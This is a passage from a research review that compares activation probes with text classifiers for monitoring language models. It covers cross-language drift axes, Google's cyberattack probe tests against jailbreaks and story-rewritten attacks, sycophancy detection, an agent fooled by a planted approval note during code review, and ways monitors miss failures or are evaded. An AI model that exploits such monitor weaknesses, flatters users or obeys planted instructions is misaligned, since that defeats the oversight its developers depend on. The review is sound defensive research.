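A more practical difficulty is that the axis differs between languages. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains only part of the difference, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one, although Chinese, which has plenty, reached only 0.62.

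They also compared the model's ordinary replies with a limit that the original researchers had set in English for activation capping, which keeps the projection above a minimum while the model writes. The average English reply was above the limit, but the average reply in each of the other 30 languages was below it. The limit was not meant as an alarm threshold, but a monitor calibrated only in English could similarly flag an ordinary answer in Swahili as a sign that the model is losing its character. The comparison relied on machine translations that no human had checked, so the exact distances may change. A developer would still have to measure normal behaviour in every language it serves before trusting the monitor there.

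## Do activation probes detect trouble better than classifiers that read the text?

A developer could avoid calibrating an axis in 31 languages by having a second language model check each conversation for problems. Kramár and colleagues say such text classifiers are already standard on the leading models. A probe therefore has to detect more than these classifiers do, or about as much for far less money.

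Studies that directly compare probes with classifiers that read text disagree. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by AI models, lists several in which probes did at least as well as monitors that read only text. In one, the task was to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe. In another, it was to detect models that lied in response to harmful requests. But the paper also cites a study in which methods that read a model's internals gave no advantage to an AI agent auditing other models.

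### What each method has to work with

A text classifier receives a transcript and an instruction in plain words. It can connect a remark in the second message with a request in the fortieth, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the instruction. A company can also run one on a chatbot whose activations it can't access. However, the classifier must process the whole conversation again, which can double the cost of running the service if the classifier is about as capable as the model it guards.

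A probe uses vectors that the guarded model has already computed. Each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so the probe gets some information about the earlier conversation without processing that text again. But a probe has no prompt to edit, so a developer who wants to detect something else has to train another one.

Activations are especially useful when a text classifier can't read the text. A model has to decode a message written in cipher before it can answer, so its activations may carry the meaning even when the classifier can't decode the cipher. Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes defended against attacks of this kind better than language models did.

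A probe can also give a score before the model starts its reply. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used the activation at the last token of the user's message to estimate how strongly Llama 3.1 8B was expressing six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity. They displayed the scores beside the chat. In a trial with 246 people, those who saw the scores were better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers chose not to use text classifiers because a model might favour a user's biases over the facts without this being obvious in its reply.

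Their evidence doesn't show that the scores reveal such hidden choices. To check the scores, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write instructions that specified a level from 1 to 10 for each trait. The scores followed the specified levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. But the instructions were in plain English, so a text classifier could probably have predicted the levels from them too.

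Some text classifiers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may mention a plan that the answer leaves out. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) accept in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* that this works reasonably well for certain behaviours in current models. But they call it fragile because future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or less faithful to what they compute, or may write none. A probe could still read those models' activations, but someone would need another way to label its training examples.

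### Google's comparison on cyberattack prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes and text classifiers on the same prompts. They wanted to guard Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detecting attacks is difficult because an attacker's request can look almost the same as a network defender's.

Their probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. The training set of 3,175 examples consisted almost entirely of short prompts and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers left out very long prompts because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory. When they trained one probe on long prompts, training cost 22 times as much.

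The text classifiers were three Gemini models, which were given a fixed instruction and asked for a verdict on each prompt. None of the eight other instructions tried reduced both the misses and the false alarms. One of the three models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the main comparison was between a probe on Flash's activations and Flash reading the prompt again as a classifier.

The researchers deliberately made the test prompts different from the training prompts. Some attacks used published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Others were attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The researchers made long prompts by combining a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic, as was a matching set of harmless conversations about security.

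For each probe, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. Compared with a missed attack, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much. The table shows results for their selected probe, Flash as a text classifier, and a linear probe that averages over all tokens.

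| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Linear probe, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 47.56% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 26.25% | 13.51% | 63.32% |
| Very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 99.13% |
| **Harmless cases flagged** | | | |
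| Multi-turn security talk | 11.48% | 19.67% | 8.20% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks. The probe did better on jailbreaks and very long prompts, but Flash did better on stories and multi-turn conversations. In multi-turn conversations, the probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash.

Judging from the percentages, the test had 259 multi-turn attacks, of which the probe missed 68 and Flash missed 35. That gap is too large to be explained by which conversations were in the test. But there were only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, of which the probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

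The multi-turn result also depends on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the same design flagged 1.64% of the harmless multi-turn conversations but missed 39.38% of the attacks. Flash gives a direct yes or no, so its error rates stayed the same. Overall, Flash had a lower total weighted error than the probe with the original weights (2.04% versus 2.64%), but a higher one with the new weights (1.32% versus 0.88%). Which method is better overall therefore depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept to catch one more attack.

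The methods are easier to compare when they flag similar numbers of harmless conversations. Another of the study's probes, which had more learned weightings and kept the highest-scoring tokens, missed 15.44% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 24.59% of the harmless conversations. Both rates are slightly worse than Flash's. However, this probe also flagged 6.53% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.7% for Flash.

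More training data might close the rest of the gap, since 41 multi-turn attacks is very few. But Flash was given only an instruction and no training for this task, and a text classifier trained on the same examples might improve too. The study compares trained probes with untrained classifiers, which are the easiest text classifiers to set up but probably not the best.

A more basic limit of the study for detecting drift is that the probes scored only users' messages, while a model's loss of character appears in its replies. The researchers also did not test whether either method could raise an alarm partway through a reply.

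### Why averaging misses a short attack

The linear probe in the table missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts because it averaged them away. Suppose ordinary tokens have a score of b, and k attack tokens have a score of a, in a prompt of n tokens. The average is

mean = b + (k/n) × (a − b)

Suppose a probe gives 300 tokens in a prompt a raw score of 5, before the sigmoid, and every other token a score of 0. The alarm sounds if the mean score exceeds 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the mean is 1.5, so the alarm sounds. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the mean is about 0.002, so it does not. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the mean scores of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.002.

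An attention probe is meant to solve this problem by learning to give suspicious tokens more weight. Suppose each attack token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the attack then has about 98% of the total weight, and the score is 4.9. In the long prompt, the 899,700 ordinary tokens reduce the attack's share to about 3%, and the score falls to 0.16. The study's ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks in very long prompts. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.34%, but made training cost 22 times as much.

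Keeping only the highest token score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. Two of the study's probes that kept the highest token scores flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, although a third such probe flagged under 2%.

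The selected probe combines the two methods by keeping the highest weighted average from any ten consecutive tokens:

window score = Σ (weight × token score) / Σ weight

In the example, the 300 attack tokens fill many whole windows, so the highest window score is 5 however long the prompt is. One stray token with a score of 5 shares its window with nine ordinary ones, so the window's average is only 0.5 if the weights are equal. A false alarm therefore requires several high scores close together, which is much rarer than a single one. With this design, training on short prompts was enough to catch 97% of the attacks in very long ones.

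Language models that monitor transcripts also generally miss more harmful actions as the transcripts get longer. In Google's study, the cheapest text classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 11% of the attacks in short prompts and 55% of those in very long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did no worse on the long prompts, though the two sets contained different attacks.

Ten-token windows suit a short attack buried in harmless text, but persona drift may be spread across a whole reply. A model that has become too intimate with a user, for example, might show it a little in every sentence. Suppose drift raises every token's score by 0.3, while random variation between tokens has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging ten independent tokens reduces that standard deviation to 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is still larger than the shift. Averaging 500 tokens reduces it to about 0.045, which makes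 the shift easy to see.

Lu and colleagues measured drift by averaging activations over each reply. A monitor could do the same and compare the averages, so that hundreds of earlier replies would not dilute a change in the latest one. It might need a second probe with short windows to detect a single dangerous sentence.

### How much the original activations add

Supporters of activation monitoring often assume that a model's internals contain information that its words don't. Oldfield and colleagues tested part of this assumption. They asked how much worse a monitor would do if it used activations from the same model rereading the transcript afterward, instead of those from the original conversation.

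Their main task was to detect sycophancy. A model read an online post whose writer asked whether they had been in the wrong, and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. It answered once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, such as the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, and only in cases where the model's answer agreed with the hint. It had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

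A second task tested whether a monitor could tell when an AI agent had fallen for a planted instruction. The agent reviewed a proposed code change, and the file it retrieved contained a note claiming that a human had already approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. When the agent accepted the change, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

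The monitors were more elaborate than a linear probe. Each was a small set of extra weights that the researchers added to the model and switched on only after the conversation ended. It could use everything the model had computed up to that point to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour.

The researchers trained four monitors to predict what happened in the original run. One was trained on the model's computations during that run, and the other three on its computations while it reread a transcript altered in one of three ways. The first alteration put the whole exchange, word for word, into a single user message. The second kept the original layout but added an opening instruction explaining that this was a replay. The third paraphrased the post.

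The table shows the sycophancy results as AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the prediction used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
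| Same words, marked as a replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Rereading the same words recovered nearly all of the performance. Using the original computations gave a consistent but small advantage of at most 0.014 over the best alternative, and for Gemma 4 12B the range of uncertainty included zero. Paraphrasing reduced performance much more, so a monitor's performance seems to depend more on the exact words than on the original run.

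On the code-review task, the original computations scored 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, and the best reread scored 0.93. For Gemma 4 12B, they scored 0.80 and 0.79. Gemma's confidence in its answer scored higher than both, at 0.82, but the difference was not conclusive.

The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model gave without a hint. Every method did worse on these cases. The model's confidence, a good predictor overall, scored as much as 0.275 lower on them than on the rest, while monitors trained on the original computations had the highest average for every model. The model was probably close to undecided in these cases, so a small change in wording could change its answer. A reread may then miss whatever decided the answer the first time.

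The original computations also helped a monitor predict, from a run without a hint, whether the model would follow a hint if given one. Oldfield and colleagues tested this only on Qwen3 14B, but the task is closer to that of a live monitor, which needs to give a warning before the model goes wrong.

All four monitors used the guarded model's own activations, so these results don't compare probes with an outside text classifier. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over ones that used only text. Oldfield and colleagues' own tasks also involved one-word answers, so their results may not carry over to behaviour that develops over a hundred turns.

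If the results do carry over, a developer could store conversations and check them later by running them through the model again, with little loss of accuracy. The main advantages of a live probe would then be its speed and low compute use, since the same model could recover most of what the probe detects by rereading the text.

### Using both

Probes and text classifiers may be more useful together than either is alone, even if neither detects trouble better than the other. *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that their errors were uncorrelated. Researchers at Anthropic have also found that probes and classifiers make different errors.

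If the selected probe's misses on multi-turn attacks were independent of Flash's, the two together would miss only about 3.5% of those attacks (26.25% × 13.51%). A system that acted when either one fired would also flag about 29% of the harmless security conversations. In practice, both would probably miss some of the same attacks, so the combined miss rate would be higher than 3.5%.

Kramár and colleagues limited the false alarms with a cascade, in which their probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped.

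### What is known about persona drift

No published study appears to compare probes with text classifiers on persona drift itself. Researchers have measured drift with both, but on different conversations and with different definitions.

Lu and colleagues used activations, while Ding and colleagues used text. To check that the shift was not an artefact of the judge model, Ding and colleagues also reduced each answer to six features that software can count, including dashes, line breaks and length. A change in these features can confirm that a model's manner has shifted, but it is very little evidence of whether the shift is dangerous.

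*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a text-only detector for drift in coding agents. An agent drifts when it forgets the user's instructions or repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. The software turns each user prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with sentences that describe good and bad ways of working. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A low score counts as drift.

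The detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions that a language model had labelled. Its performance depended heavily on the wording of the comparison sentences. In a test on synthetic prompts, general maxims such as "verify before claiming done" did no better than chance, at 0.51, while first-person descriptions of specific actions scored 0.79. Wang regards activation methods as complementary and expects them to give a finer signal.

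This detector reads the user's prompts, so it may detect situations in which agents tend to go wrong, whether or not this agent has. A probe for persona drift could have the same problem. If distressed messages usually come before a low projection, the probe could score well by detecting distress, and it would then flag conversations in which the model was responding well.

There is better evidence that language models can detect changes of tone. Gemini 3 Flash labelled where the tone shifts in conversations for *ConvoDrift* (2026), and its labels closely matched the majority view of human annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.888, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a change of tone can be appropriate, as when a chatbot becomes gentler after a user mentions a death in the family.

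In the most serious cases, such as a reply that encourages suicide, the harm is in the words themselves, so a text classifier has a good chance of recognising it without special training. A probe would be more valuable if the activations changed several replies earlier, while the conversation still looked harmless. The drift experiments give some reason to hope for this, but they haven't shown how often it happens or how much warning it would give.

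A direct test would run the probe and the text classifier on the same long conversations, in which people had marked the reply where the model's behaviour became harmful. The researchers would set both detectors to flag the same share of harmless conversations, including ones with grieving users and with novelists who want a different voice. They would then count how many harmful conversations each detector caught, and how many replies before the marked one. If the probe fired only on replies that the text classifier also flagged, its only advantages would be speed and cost.

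## Does a live probe still depend on a list of foreseen failures?

Someone running that comparison would first have to decide which replies count as harmful. Developers have to make the same decision whenever they train a probe, and the main objection to replacing tests with live monitoring stems from this.

A safety check covers only what someone has listed in advance, a difficulty known as the enumeration problem. To test a model before release, developers need a list of conversations. With a live monitor, users supply the conversations, but a trained probe detects only the kinds of failure labeled in its training data, so developers still need a list of failures. The objection is that live monitoring moves the enumeration problem from conversations to failures without solving it.

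### What a probe's developers have to list

For each kind of failure, developers need a description clear enough to label examples by, the labelled examples, and separate data for setting the threshold. To detect just one kind, requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues collected nine categories of data, five of attacks and four of harmless prompts. Security experts chose and labelled the short attacks. They also chose harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

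The choice of data also affected which probe the team chose. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on only two of the nine categories, short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. They used the same two categories to set the threshold. In the final tests, another of the 100 versions was often much better, and the researchers suggest that a better mix of data might have helped them choose a version that performed closer to it.

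To detect drift, a developer would need similar data for possessiveness, encouragement of delusions and every other failure on the list, along with examples of harmless conversations that resemble these failures, such as a chatbot comforting a widower.

Some researchers hope to list all the features inside a model and check that none is dangerous, an approach called enumerative safety. A feature is a concept that the model represents in its activations, such as a language, a city or an intention to deceive. This third kind of list would come from the model itself, so people would have to recognise dangerous features but would not have to foresee conversations or failures.

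### Can one probe cover many contexts?

Defenders of live monitoring can answer that there are far fewer kinds of failure than conversations. Nobody could list 10^30 conversations, but a developer could plausibly list 20 kinds of harm. That list would be enough if one probe per kind worked in every conversation.

Google's selected probe reliably detected only some of the kinds of attack missing from its training data. It caught nearly all the published jailbreaks and the attacks in very long prompts, where simpler probes had failed. But it missed many of the attacks rewritten as stories, which were also new to it, and many multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data to work across contexts. Developers therefore still have to find out where their probe fails and collect examples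 from those contexts.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested safety probes on curated prompts from BeaverTails and real users' prompts from Toxic-chat. Six models replied to both sets of prompts, and the same separate safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Linear probes, each trained and tested on a single model, predicted these labels from the activations for the reply. The probes had an average AUROC of about 0.93 when the training and test prompts came from the same collection. The average fell to 0.78 when they came from different collections, so the probes ranked about one in five pairs of safe and unsafe replies the wrong way round.

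The two collections may also contain different kinds of harm, so the change of context may not explain the whole drop. Still, "unsafe reply" is the sort of broad category a developer might put on a short list of foreseen failures, and a probe for it did not transfer well.

Even so, the list can stay manageable. Suppose a developer wants to check 20 kinds of failure in each of ten contexts, such as long chats, fiction and several languages. The 3/n rule requires 300 examples to show a miss rate below 1%, so checking every combination would take 20 × 10 × 300, or 60,000, examples. A large company could collect that many, but it would have to create or find them before relying on the monitor, and someone would also have to list the ten contexts in advance.

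### Flagging whatever is unusual

A developer can avoid listing failures by looking for anything abnormal, a method called anomaly detection. Software records the activations from many ordinary conversations and measures how far each new activation lies from them. The distance has to allow for how much each number in the activation normally varies. Suppose ordinary activations consist of two numbers that average (4, 1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An activation at (6, 1) is two standard deviations from the average. An activation at (4, 1.5) is closer in a straight line but five standard deviations away, so it is much more unusual.

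For thousands of numbers that vary together, statisticians use the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the ordinary activations, and Σ is a table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair varies together. The developer can set the threshold without any examples of failure, for instance at the distance that only 1 in 1,000 ordinary replies exceeds. The Assistant Axis simplifies this idea by measuring departure from the default character in only one direction.

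But many unusual things are harmless. An angel persona lies about as far along the Assistant Axis as a demon persona, and a detector that uses every direction would also react to a rare dialect or an eighteenth-century letter a user pasted in. A detector that measures distance from ordinary data can miss common failures. If a model flatters nearly everyone, flattery is part of the ordinary data and will not raise the distance.

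The developer also has to define what is ordinary, and a poor definition produces false alarms. Bakker and Louizos measured how far each test example lay from the nearest of a set of reference examples. The distances were larger when the references came from the curated prompts and the test examples from real users. They were trying to explain why their probes transferred badly and did not build an anomaly detector, but a detector with the same references would probably flag a lot of real use as anomalous.

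Real traffic makes a better reference. A new model has none on its first day, but its developer could run it on past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, and record the activations. Nobody would need to list normal contexts, but any failures in those conversations would count as normal unless someone found and removed them.

Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for review than to interrupting them. It could flag a failure that nobody had listed, but, as with any monitor, its flag rate would not show how many such failures it missed.

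### Finding concepts that nobody named

Another way to find unlisted failures is to let software propose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z, in which only a few entries can differ from zero. It then uses z to build an approximation of the original activation, x̂. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error:

error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Because only a few entries can be used for any one piece of text, each tends to represent a single concept. To identify that concept, researchers give a language model some texts that produce a high value for the entry and some that produce a low one, and ask what the high-value texts have in common. Concepts identified this way include the Byzantine Empire and the symptoms of meningitis.

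Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers using the autoencoder's entries did no better than those using the original activations. This is unsurprising, since the entries only approximate the activations and contain less information. As an example of discovery, they describe a study of chatbot training data in which human raters had chosen between replies. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that predicted the raters' choices, without naming any in advance, and found that raters often chose toxic replies.

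A developer could use the same method on conversations that led to complaints, comparing them with similar ones that did not. Suppose one entry had high values mainly in the conversations that led to complaints, and a language model described it as "discouraging the user from seeing friends". The developer could check that description against the transcripts, label more examples and train an ordinary probe. Peng and colleagues point out that once researchers have named a concept, they can label data for it directly and no longer need the autoencoder. They can therefore discard an entry that proves unreliable, whereas the same entry would cause errors if used for live detection.

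This procedure adds to the list of failures but doesn't remove the need for a list. It also needs something to predict, such as complaints, which arrive only after users have had a bad experience. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find differences between two versions of a model, so a developer could compare a new model with its predecessor on long simulated conversations and look for surprising changes. This comparison might find a failure before any user encountered it, but it would itself be a form of testing before release.

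Sparse autoencoders are the most obvious tool for enumerative safety, but their limitations show that it is still far off. An autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so a dangerous concept could be in the part it leaves out. Its dictionary also has too many entries for people to describe by hand, so the check would depend on descriptions by a language model, which may be wrong.

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's features might not show what was dangerous. Researchers have found a feature for the dangers of bleach and ammonia, but a model needs that concept to warn people against mixing them. Conversely, warmth, agreement and the subject of death are each harmless alone, but a model that combines them in reply to a suicidal user could do serious harm. A list of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, so checking combinations would bring back the enumeration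 problem on a larger scale.

### Asking open questions about activations

A developer might prefer to ask what is going on inside the model. Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer, in plain words, questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles.

The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and a placeholder token for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

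h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The fraction scales v to a length of 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. If h has a length of 10 and v a length of 2, the software multiplies v by 5 before adding it. The oracle then continues as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took about 90 GPU hours.

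They then tested the oracles on models with habits that the training had not covered. Some of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without using it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. But on one of three tests with secrets, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

Other models had learned to give bad advice on a single subject, such as risky investments. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's on unrelated prompts, and a second model used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject. A higher score required detecting that something was wrong with the model, as a monitor would need to do. Detecting this may have been impossible in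 this test, because most of the altered models behaved normally on other subjects.

Oracles can therefore reveal things that nobody listed, but they are unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs frequently guessed wrong and answered even when confidence was low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and used activations from several layers. This raised the score on their own tests, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracles still often made things up.

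Asking an oracle the same question several times helps separate knowledge from guesswork. In another version of the secret-word test, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. A monitor that worked this way would make few false claims but miss most of what it was meant to detect. It would also have to generate ten answers each time, while a linear probe only computes a weighted sum.

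Yes-or-no questions are quicker, but they bring back the need for labelled examples. On a test for sycophancy, an earlier oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" regardless of the evidence. The difference between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. An operator would have to choose a threshold to turn that difference into an alarm, and would need examples of sycophancy to know how many cases the alarm missed. Bauer and colleagues also trained their oracles further on specific detection tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

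An operator can also ask open questions without using activations. A text classifier could judge whether anything in a conversation would worry a sensible reader, without a list of the possible reasons. An oracle might even answer by reconstructing the text from the activations. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful for complex questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and for models whose output leaves out much of their reasoning. For a live monitor, this suggests using an oracle to investigate a few suspicious conversations after a detector that needs less compute has picked them out.

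### What happens when the model changes

Even a developer with a complete list of failures would have to check each probe again whenever the model changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models. The study covered four kinds of probe and 12 kinds of update. With different layers and training samples, this made 2,520 combinations, all with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

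Some updates only quantized the model, meaning that they stored its numbers less precisely. After these updates, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 combinations, and it never fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. The other updates fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights. After these, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in between 43% and 54% of the combinations, depending on the method, and it fell below 0.70 in almost 14%.

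The next table shows how much the four probes lost across all the updates. The values are medians, except in the last column. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the probe catches, measured here with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall | Lost 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.09 | −7 points | 57% |
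| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.02 | −10 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.01 | −12 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless ones that sound unsafe | 0.99 | −0.01 | −3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC hardly changed, but its recall fell by about 12 percentage points, more than any other probe's. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a monitor on live traffic has to use a strict one. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could miss a large rise in undetected cases.

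The updates mostly moved the relevant information rather than destroying it. In a check of 42 combinations, new probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss. For example, if a probe gives weight only to the first of two numbers and fine-tuning moves the signal to the second, the old probe will miss the signal, but a new one can easily find it.

An old probe can be repaired after a model update without new labelled data. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a formula that converts new activations into their old equivalents. The old probe then scored the converted activations. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the conversion repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or rose above 0.70, but most results were much better. Probes for personal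 information returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

The repair needs no labels, but confirming that it worked requires labelled test data. To check a probe on requests, a developer can reuse the old labelled data, because a request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it. A probe for drift would be harder to check, because drift appears in the replies, and people or a judge model would have to label the updated model's new ones. Reply probes may also be more fragile. In a small check of 12 combinations, Duan found that probes on replies lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

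Duan could also predict fairly well which probes an update would damage. A developer who checked only the 30% of combinations with the highest predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than one who used simpler ways of choosing. That would help a company with hundreds of probes, but Duan warns that a prediction can't replace a new measurement. The models in the study were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the probes judged single prompts, not long conversations.

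### Moving a probe to a different model

Replacing a model disrupts a probe more than fine-tuning the model does, because the new model's activations may have a different length and their numbers will mean different things. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes did no better than chance in their main tests when transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models have the same activation length and number of layers.

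Their solution, published in October 2026, describes each example by its angles to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Here u is the activation for the new example, and v is the activation for an anchor. Suppose one model has an activation of (1, 1) for a conversation and activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two anchors. The angle between the conversation and each anchor is 45°. A second model might have the same activations rotated by 90°, which gives (−1, 1) for the conversation and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) for the anchors. An ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) would score the conversation 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, but both angles are still 45°.

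Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers before measuring the angles. They trained a probe on the angles in one model and applied it unchanged to a second model. The second model only had to process the anchors once, and nobody had to label its replies. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a reply was unsafe. For each transfer, the researchers chose which model's probe to use without looking at labels from the second model.

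| Where the probe was tested | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Other models in the original group of six | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Transfer within the original group preserved most of the performance, but results for the last two models were much worse. The BeaverTails figures for the three newer models are also uncertain, because only 1% to 5% of their replies were unsafe. This problem will recur whenever a monitor is tested on a well-behaved model, because better-behaved models produce fewer failures to test it on.

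When a probe fails to transfer to a new model, the failure may not be obvious. Another probe, trained to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem would be correct, had an AUROC of 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe could not use. Detecting the failure required labelled answers from GPT-OSS-20B.

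In a separate test, the researchers asked each model whether its own reply to a BeaverTails prompt was safe, and used a probe to predict the right answer. Transfer reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84. The loss was again larger at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, where recall fell from 82% to 61%.

Anchors protected probes better against small updates. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, in a test modelled on Duan's. Ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. They left multi-turn conversations to future work, so nobody yet knows whether a drift probe would transfer as well. A developer could reasonably use a transferred probe on the day a new model is released, but would need fresh labelled examples to know how far to trust it.

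### How much of the objection survives

A live monitor can detect some failures that no one foresaw. Anomaly detectors, oracles and text classifiers with broad instructions can all do this, and even a trained probe sometimes works in contexts missing from its training data. A list of kinds of failure is also much shorter than a list of conversations, and most of it will still apply when the model changes. But deliberate evasion weakens probes, because people who know how a monitor works can search for wording that gets past it.

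The objection remains strong when a developer has to show how well the monitor works. Every method discussed here needs examples of a kind of failure to measure how often the monitor misses it. Developers have no examples of failures nobody has thought of, so the miss rate for those is unknown. Adding an anomaly detector might catch some of them, but a developer could not count on it when deciding to drop a test.

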